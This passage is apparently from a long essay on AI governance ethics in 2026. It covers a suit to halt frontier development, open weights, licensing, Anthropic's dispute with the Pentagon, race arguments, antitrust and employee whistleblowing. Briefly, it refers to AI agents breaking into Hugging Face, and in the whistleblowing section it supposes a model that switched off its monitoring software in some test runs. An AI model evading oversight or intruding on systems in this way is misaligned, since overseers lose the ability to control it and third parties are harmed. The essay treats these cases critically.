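On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, an order no regulator had issued. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

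A court can order a company to stop doing something and hold it in contempt if it disobeys, which is a more direct power than the Commission has under Article 93. Claimants seeking such an order aren't asking for compensation, so they don't have to wait until a catastrophe has happened.

They face serious obstacles, though. Like LASST in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, they must show that they have lost money or property. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but taking a risk isn't unlawful just because a company knew about it. A judge would also have to decide which models count as too advanced and then supervise five companies' research for years. California courts sometimes decline cases like this that would require them to do a regulator's job. And an order would bind only the defendants, so other developers could carry on.

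A narrower order would be easier to obtain and enforce. For example, a judge could forbid a company from running hacking tests on systems with an internet connection without deciding whether frontier AI as a whole is too dangerous. Even if the broader suit fails, it may force the companies to explain under oath why they keep building something their leaders call a threat to humanity.

### Weights that nobody can recall

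All of these powers depend on somebody still controlling the model. OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on servers they own or rent, so either company could obey a recall by switching off access. Other developers publish their models' weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Anyone can then download, copy and run the model on their own hardware, and the developer can't switch off those copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

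A regulator could order the developer to take down the original file and tell large hosting sites to do the same. This would slow the model's spread but would not remove copies from private computers or from countries that ignored the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Theft has the same effect as publication, which is why Amodei's proposal includes security standards for weights that companies keep private.

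The last real chance to stop an open model comes before its weights are published. Publishing weights helps researchers study safety and helps small companies avoid depending on a few large suppliers. For most models, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. But a developer who publishes weights can't correct a mistake later, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of safety than for a model the developer can still switch off. A company could also first offer a model through its own servers for several months, then publish the weights if nothing serious goes wrong.

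Just Security identifies the supply of computing power as another point where governments could intervene. Few companies make the advanced chips that frontier models need, and few cloud providers rent them out, so governments could make access conditional on a risk assessment. This would work best before training. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so controls on chips would do much less to contain a model whose weights were already public.

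### Does licensing protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing suspect that leading AI companies want rules that keep out competitors. Amodei's proposal is open to that suspicion because he runs one of the companies that could most easily afford to comply. If an independent review cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 40% to the cost of one that took $50 million.

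A licensing law could spare smaller companies by covering only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A start-up that spends $50 million on a model would then need no licence, and the power to block a release would apply first to the incumbents, which have the most capable models. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Otherwise the law would miss dangerous models, but if lawmakers lowered the threshold too far, the law would cover the smaller companies it was meant to spare.

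Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that oversight somewhat favours large companies, and that proportionate rules and shared supervisory services would reduce but not remove this advantage. A levy based on revenue would also help, because the largest companies would pay for most of the supervision, including that of their smaller rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues also insist that the laboratories must not write the rules.

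Challengers would still be at some disadvantage, but that seems worth accepting for a power that could prevent an irreversible accident. A small company with a dangerous model can do as much harm as a large one. The charge is still a good reason to be suspicious of particular rules. If a licence required expensive paperwork that didn't help show whether a model was dangerous, it would protect only the incumbents.

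## May an AI company refuse its own government?

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and they may want a model for work its developer won't support. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic ruled out two uses, and the government responded by trying to bar it from all federal work.

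### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits, and it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

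In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

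The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should set the limits. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. But on 26 February he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

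Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

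### The penalties and the court rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In March he formally excluded Anthropic from defence supply under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

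Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended most of the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic fell outside the first of the two laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. An official, Emil Michael, had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in the memo that justified the designation. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

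The second law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions made under it. On 25 September that court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so the majority thought the risk was real. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

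The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But Lin thought the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, whereas the appeals court thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin's ruling therefore gives more protection to a company that criticises the government than to one that quietly refuses its terms. Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude for the disputed uses, and Lin accepted that the department may choose another supplier. For now, an American AI company may refuse the military's terms, but the military may respond by keeping the company's products out of defence systems.

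On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

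### Arguments for refusing

Philosophers call it *complicity* when a person is responsible for contributing to a wrong that somebody else carries out. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife isn't complicit in a stabbing she had no reason to expect, but she may be if the customer has just threatened to kill his neighbour. Similarly, a company that sells the military a targeting system it believes will pick the wrong targets can't put all the blame on the officer who uses it.

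Anthropic had a better claim to authority on its limit on autonomous weapons than on its limit on surveillance. It knows a lot about how Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserved weight, although the military can test the claim and a better model might make it false. How closely the state should watch its citizens is a moral and political question, on which Anthropic has no special authority. But Anthropic needed much less authority to refuse to sell Claude for surveillance than to forbid everyone from conducting it.

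The other argument for refusal is that nobody owes the state every service it wants. After its employees protested in 2018, Google did not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Even some of Anthropic's critics accept this principle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, disagrees with Lin's August decision but writes that a company may "decline its business" with the government.

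### Arguments from democratic authority

Thayer objects more narrowly to a supplier that sells the military a system it depends on and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders need to know the system will be available. Hegseth made the broader argument that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives" like Amodei, whom voters can't remove as they can a president.

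A company's refusal matters less when the government can easily replace that company. If several companies offer similar models, the department can buy from another and keep its policy. Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors therefore weakened his complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto. But if only one company had a good enough model, or if all the leading companies adopted the same limits, suppliers could in effect decide defence policy. Switching also takes time, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

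Democratic control was also weaker here than Hegseth implied. He required "any lawful use" in AI contracts through a memorandum, without a vote in Congress, and voters can't easily judge classified operations. Still, unlike Amodei, he answers to an elected president and to Congress. That is a good reason for the government to have the last word on what the military does, but it doesn't oblige every company to help or justify stopping a company from doing unrelated business. Lin wrote in March that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)).

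### A lawful use, an unlawful order and an emergency

Suppose an agency buys phone location records from data brokers and asks an AI model to build a profile of every adult in a city. This might be lawful, because much of American surveillance law dates from before anyone could do it cheaply. But Schwarz (2026) observes in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". A company may refuse to take part, and should say so before it signs a contract, so that the agency can plan. The democratic argument against refusing would be stronger if Congress had openly debated and approved the programme. The company could still decline, but it could no longer argue that the law was out of date.

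An unlawful order is easier to judge, because winning an election doesn't entitle a government to break the law, and a contract clause that allows lawful uses doesn't cover unlawful ones. But it is hard for a company to find out that a use is unlawful. The government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and Anthropic can't read the military's instructions to Claude or shut the model down once the military has it. A company that fears unlawful use therefore has to act before delivery, and a ban on a whole category of use may be the only protection it can write into a contract. That ban will also exclude some lawful, harmless uses.

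Refusal is hardest to defend in an emergency, because no officer facing incoming missiles should have to phone a software company for permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

The limits could not have stopped that officer, though, because they were only contract terms. She could have used Claude and dealt with the legal dispute afterwards. An unreliable model is still unreliable in an emergency, and a mistaken launch could kill the people she was trying to protect. The sensible course is to agree on exceptions in advance and test the model for them. A supplier that could switch off its model and did so during a battle would deserve blame, even if it had been free to refuse the contract.

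Michael feared something like this after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use. The government later conceded that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a model already in use, and based its case on the risk that the company might tamper with future versions.

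### What the contract settles

A clause allowing all lawful uses leaves the choice of use to the military, but American law shifts only part of the responsibility with it. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company can escape liability for a defective military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Amodei's emails about Claude's weaknesses are the kind of warning the third condition requires. The first condition is harder to meet, since nobody can specify precisely what a language model will do.

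If the contract bans certain uses, the department is at fault when it breaks the ban. The company still has some responsibility if it had good reason to expect the breach and delivered the model anyway. A contract could instead require the department to get the company's approval before each sensitive military operation. The company would then share the blame for every operation it approved, often without seeing the intelligence behind it. Both sides therefore have a reason to avoid such a term.

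### Could the government force a company to supply a model?

Excluding a company puts pressure on it but doesn't force it to supply anything. The Defense Production Act might, because it lets the government make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. But the Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude for autonomous warfare. The government could reply that the limits are only contractual, so it is ordering the same model under different terms. An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because Anthropic would have to make a new product. Hegseth isn't publicly known to have carried out his threat to use the Act, so the question remains open.

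A president could also try to take over a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Congress could give a president such authority over AI companies. Even then, the government would need engineers to run and improve the models, and it would struggle to stop them from resigning.

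### When the government asks a company to stop

While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not announce a pause. In it, the companies said they had told the government first, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards against misuse.

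The companies needed a better reason to refuse the NSA than Anthropic needed to refuse the Pentagon in February. The complicity argument supported Anthropic's refusal, because a company that declines to help with surveillance keeps out of a possible wrong. Here the same argument supports a pause, since continuing research into breaking codes may put strangers' bank accounts and medical records at risk.

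In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If rivals find the same weaknesses, a pause could leave defenders less time to replace the vulnerable systems.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. It reportedly knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and kept it secret for its own use. The flaw leaked, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A company could reasonably agree to a short pause and ask the agency to put its reasons in writing, set an end date, and submit the request for review by a body with no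 interest in leaving the weaknesses unfixed.

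## Does a race with rivals excuse a company that carries on?

Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing cryptography research because others may make the same discoveries. AI companies often defend building frontier models in a similar way. Their defence has two premises:

1. If we stop, our rivals will produce the same result.
2. An act that changes nothing is not wrong.

If both premises are true, it isn't wrong for the company to carry on. But the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer whose client had a second killer waiting, so at least one premise needs closer examination.

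### Would stopping change anything?

The first premise is true only if rivals would build the same thing, at the same time and with the same risks. Anthropic's chief executive in effect denies this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that the danger from AI depends largely on what its builders choose to do. If so, the risks could differ depending on who builds it.

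Halting can matter a great deal even if a company's rivals then do nearly everything it would have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI disaster that kills ten million people is 5% if the company carries on and 4.9% if it halts. Halting then prevents 10,000 expected deaths, which is 0.1% of ten million. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic, and warned that nuclear engineers must not make it.

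Halting might also make things worse. If the company's researchers and customers moved to a more careless rival, the chance of disaster could rise to 5.1%, and halting would then add 10,000 expected deaths. So the calculation doesn't show that a company should stop, but the company does have to work out whether halting would raise or lower the risk, and can't assume it would have no effect.

A company that relies on the first premise must also apply it to the good it does. If rivals would cause the same disaster anyway, they would presumably discover the same medicines, so the company can't count those medicines in its favour.

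A halt could also change what other people do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which the blogger Scott Alexander has opposed. As its name suggests, the proposal is meant to alert others as well as to stop the company's own work. If a leading laboratory gave up billions of dollars because it thought its work too dangerous, governments might take the danger more seriously than they would after another written warning.

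### Would it be wrong if it changed nothing?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the second premise in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one bowl. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover thought that each bandit was responsible for his share of the harm, even though no villager could detect it.

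Parfit imagined a thousand torturers. Each used to torture one victim by turning a dial a thousand times, and the victim couldn't feel the difference any single turn made. Now each torturer presses a button that turns each victim's dial once. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

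Neither example quite matches a race. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps an extra bean, but if one AI company stops, a rival may do that company's share of the harm as well as its own. Parfit had a closer example, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither made any difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit looked for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by *all* acting differently. In his example that group is the two gunmen, and in a race it may be every company that could build the dangerous model.

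Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are responsible for what they take part in, whether or not their own contribution makes a difference. So many aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945 that no single crew had much effect on the destruction. Kutz still held each airman accountable, because each intended to do his part in the raid. His argument is harder to apply to competitors, because they don't share a plan as the airmen did. Google doesn't intend to contribute to OpenAI's models and might be glad to see OpenAI stop. Kutz's account is a better guide to complicity within a company, or between a company and the investors who pay for its training runs.

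Parfit's argument is therefore the more damaging one for AI companies. But it shows that carrying on is wrong only if the companies *together* are taking an unreasonable risk. The excuse matters to executives who think the industry is going too fast and keep up with it anyway, since those who think its speed is safe don't need it.

### The case for a careful developer

Amodei's own defence of Anthropic is stronger because he claims that the company *does* make a difference. He argues that a careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals towards safer practices, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they want to match whatever attracts good staff. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more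 interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

A company can't consistently argue both that its carefulness makes a difference and that its rivals would produce the same result without it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could take a job developing chemical weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and advance the research faster. If only the consequences matter, George should accept, though Williams thought this left out George's integrity. George would do good in the job by working slowly, but an AI company has to work about as fast as its rivals to stay at the frontier.

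Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as well as towards better safety. He believes Anthropic's safety standards are still much too low. If he is right, rivals that copy them don't gain enough safety to make up for the time lost to faster development.

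The theory would gain support if rivals adopted costly safeguards they hadn't planned until Anthropic adopted them, and if they didn't speed up whenever Anthropic released a better model. OpenAI's promise in September to admit outside evaluators, soon after Anthropic made the same promise, supports the theory. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company had reason to make the promise anyway. Anthropic had also pledged to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge in February, which counts against the theory because competition seems to have lowered the careful company's standards.

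Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely. To check this, outsiders would need to know in advance which test results would lead the company to stop.

### What company leaders said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to control the results. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace frontier AI development. They did not commit their own companies to slowing down. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing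 these mechanisms before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress without a halt to training. He had two main reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. He proposed three steps:

- *Evaluators*: each company gives outside evaluators permanent access. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
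- *Agreement among democracies*: companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
- *Global agreement*: democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

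Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Nvidia could lose sales if AI development slowed. If only a few laboratories paused, it could also undermine the pause by selling the chips they didn't buy to somebody else.

Critics questioned the laboratories' motives. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the call might be sincere but thought a slower pace would also suit the leading laboratories strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. A company's self-interest is a good reason not to let it decide alone what counts as a slowdown, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

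Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### What Anthropic did alone

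A company can delay its own work without its rivals' permission. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable.

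Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The comparison is uneven because the wait would apply to every major new model, while the training delay happens once. All these figures also come from a model with wide uncertainty. But if they are roughly right, a leading company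 can make a modest difference alone, so the first premise is false for such a company.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic has not adopted one voluntarily. Häggström thinks this is indefensible, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. By his calculation, a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would gain only 84 days. His principle is hard to dispute if waiting delays the disaster, but it is less clear what Anthropic should do if a longer wait would let a less careful rival take the lead.

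Anthropic also helped to create the pressure it is under. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in the eleven months to August 2026 it entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion. Commitments on that scale will make it hard to slow down, but Anthropic chose to make them, so they are a poor excuse for going fast. In November an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Most of that year came before Amodei's September essay, so the finding doesn't show that he broke his word.

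### Antitrust law

Companies would have to agree on a common limit to the pace of AI development, and competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking the law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

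The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Rivals who each decide to slow down after reading one another's essays have not necessarily made one. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1961 that American companies may lobby together for laws that restrict competition, and Amodei was partly asking for the government's help.

Good intentions would be a weak defence of a private agreement to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The laboratories would have to make a similar claim.

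Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes experts' answers to a question about an exemption. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

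A company can already seek such guidance by describing its plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it does not intend to sue, though this wouldn't stop private claimants like the subscribers. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and giving participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An exemption for AI might therefore need no new law if the president wanted companies to slow down.

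Antitrust law is a much better reason for refusing to coordinate release dates with rivals than for withholding news of a security flaw from them. It does not justify a company's refusal to slow down on its own.

### How a conditional promise works

A company that is afraid to stop alone can promise to stop if its rivals do. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for one company. Its rival has the same preferences.

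| | The rival pauses | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 4 | 1 |
| **We carry on** | 3 | 2 |

In what game theorists call an *assurance game*, each company does better by carrying on if its rival carries on and by pausing if its rival pauses. Two companies can therefore end up racing even though both would prefer a joint pause. The laboratories' leaders described roughly this situation in September.

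If two companies each promise to pause only after the other has paused, neither will pause. Each promise has to depend instead on the other company making the same promise. For example, a company could promise to pause on 1 March if its three main rivals have made the same promise by then. Many treaties work this way, taking effect only when enough countries have ratified them.

Suppose that carrying on while the rival pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market. Each company then does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so a promise to pause won't hold on its own. Each needs to be able to find out quickly whether the other is cheating, and to resume work if it is. Outside evaluators with access to both companies could help detect cheating. Governments have done something similar with weapons. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the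 American and Soviet inspectors who visited each other's missile sites under a 1987 agreement.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI kept the power to judge whether a rival qualified, and there is no public sign that it has ever acted on the promise.

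A public promise aimed at competitors can also be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using its chief executive's remarks on an investor call to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled the case. An AI company could reduce the risk by making its promise to the government, for instance by agreeing to a 90-day wait as soon as a regulator imposes the same wait on its rivals. Amodei's request to Congress comes close to this.

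A company can promise to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. If they refuse, it loses little, because it can carry on as before. A company that blames the race for its speed should therefore be willing to publish the terms on which it would slow down. If it won't, its rivals are probably not the only reason it carries on.

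## What should an employee who objects do?

An engineer who thinks her employer is taking an unreasonable risk can object internally, refuse a particular task, report the danger to someone outside the company, resign, or stay and try to change its decisions. She can't offer on the company's behalf to slow down if its rivals do, though the company itself can.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when their organisation goes wrong. *Exit* means leaving, and *voice* means trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or protesting. An employee who refuses one task but keeps her job does a little of both, since she withdraws part of her labour and stays to argue.

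Managers listen more carefully to employees who might leave, so being able to quit gives objections some of their force. But the people who care most about an organisation are often the first to leave, which leaves fewer people to complain. If all the most worried researchers at an AI company resigned, there might be hardly anyone left to object to its next release.

Hirschman also saw that leaving is a poor escape from a harm that affects everybody. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can buy another and forget about it. A researcher who leaves an AI company because she fears a catastrophe no longer contributes to the risk, but the catastrophe could still kill her, so she has a reason to keep arguing after she leaves.

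An employee who stays to object also risks being heard without changing anything. Hirschman illustrated this with an account by James Thomson, a White House official during the Vietnam War, of what Thomson called the "domestication of dissenters". Officials who doubted the war stayed in order to influence it, and their colleagues came to treat them as the house doubters. President Johnson would greet one of them, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The doubters felt they had spoken up and their colleagues felt they had listened, but the bombing continued.

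### When to report outside the company

An employee who reports her company's wrongdoing to outsiders is a whistleblower. She usually breaks a promise of confidentiality and may harm colleagues who did nothing wrong, so philosophers have asked what could justify it. The business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known answer in the early 1980s. He thought whistleblowing was *permissible* if an employee met the first three of these conditions, and *required* if she met all five:

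1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. Her superior did nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, including the board if she can reach it.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

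Suppose Maya tests AI agents for a developer in California. In 6 of 200 test runs, a new model switched off the software that was monitoring it. Her manager rated the finding as minor, the head of safety didn't answer her message, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks.

An agent that nobody is monitoring could do serious harm, and Maya has told her manager, so she meets the first two conditions. She doesn't yet meet the third, because she hasn't gone to the board. But if the board won't meet until after the release, it would be unreasonable to make her wait.

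Maya's test logs probably satisfy the fourth condition, but the fifth is doubtful. California's regulators can't block a release, so she might report to them, lose her career and change nothing. On De George's account, she would then be free to keep quiet. Oddly, this means employees have less of a duty to warn the public where regulators are weak, which is where the public most depends on warnings.

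Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that real whistleblowers seldom fit these conditions. They usually suffer greatly for coming forward, often fail to prevent the harm, and sometimes act only after it has happened. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* in January 1986. His managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly then told the official inquiry what had happened. It was too late to save the crew, but few people think he should have stayed silent.

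Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows if it comes from her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, the organisation is engaged in serious wrongdoing, and her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out. Her beliefs about the wrongdoing and her part in it must be justified and true, but she doesn't need a good chance of success.

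If the company cites Maya's tests as evidence that the model is safe, her work helps to mislead people, and Davis would require her to speak. Resigning quietly wouldn't be enough, because the company could go on citing the tests.

The theories also differ on whether a colleague in payroll who sees the logs by accident must speak up. His work adds almost nothing to the release, so he has no duty to do so under Davis's theory, even if one email from him could prevent a disaster. That seems wrong. Davis could reply that he has an ordinary duty, unrelated to his job, to help strangers in danger. But then Maya has that duty too, and it depends on the factors De George considered, such as how bad the harm is and whether speaking up would help.

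Maya could also be mistaken. A fault in the test software might explain her six runs, and someone on another team might already know about it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's employees each saw only part of what was happening, so a person who sees something alarming is right to start by telling someone who can see more. Maya therefore has reason to ask questions first, but the chance that she is wrong is a weak reason to drop the matter if nobody answers them.

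### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

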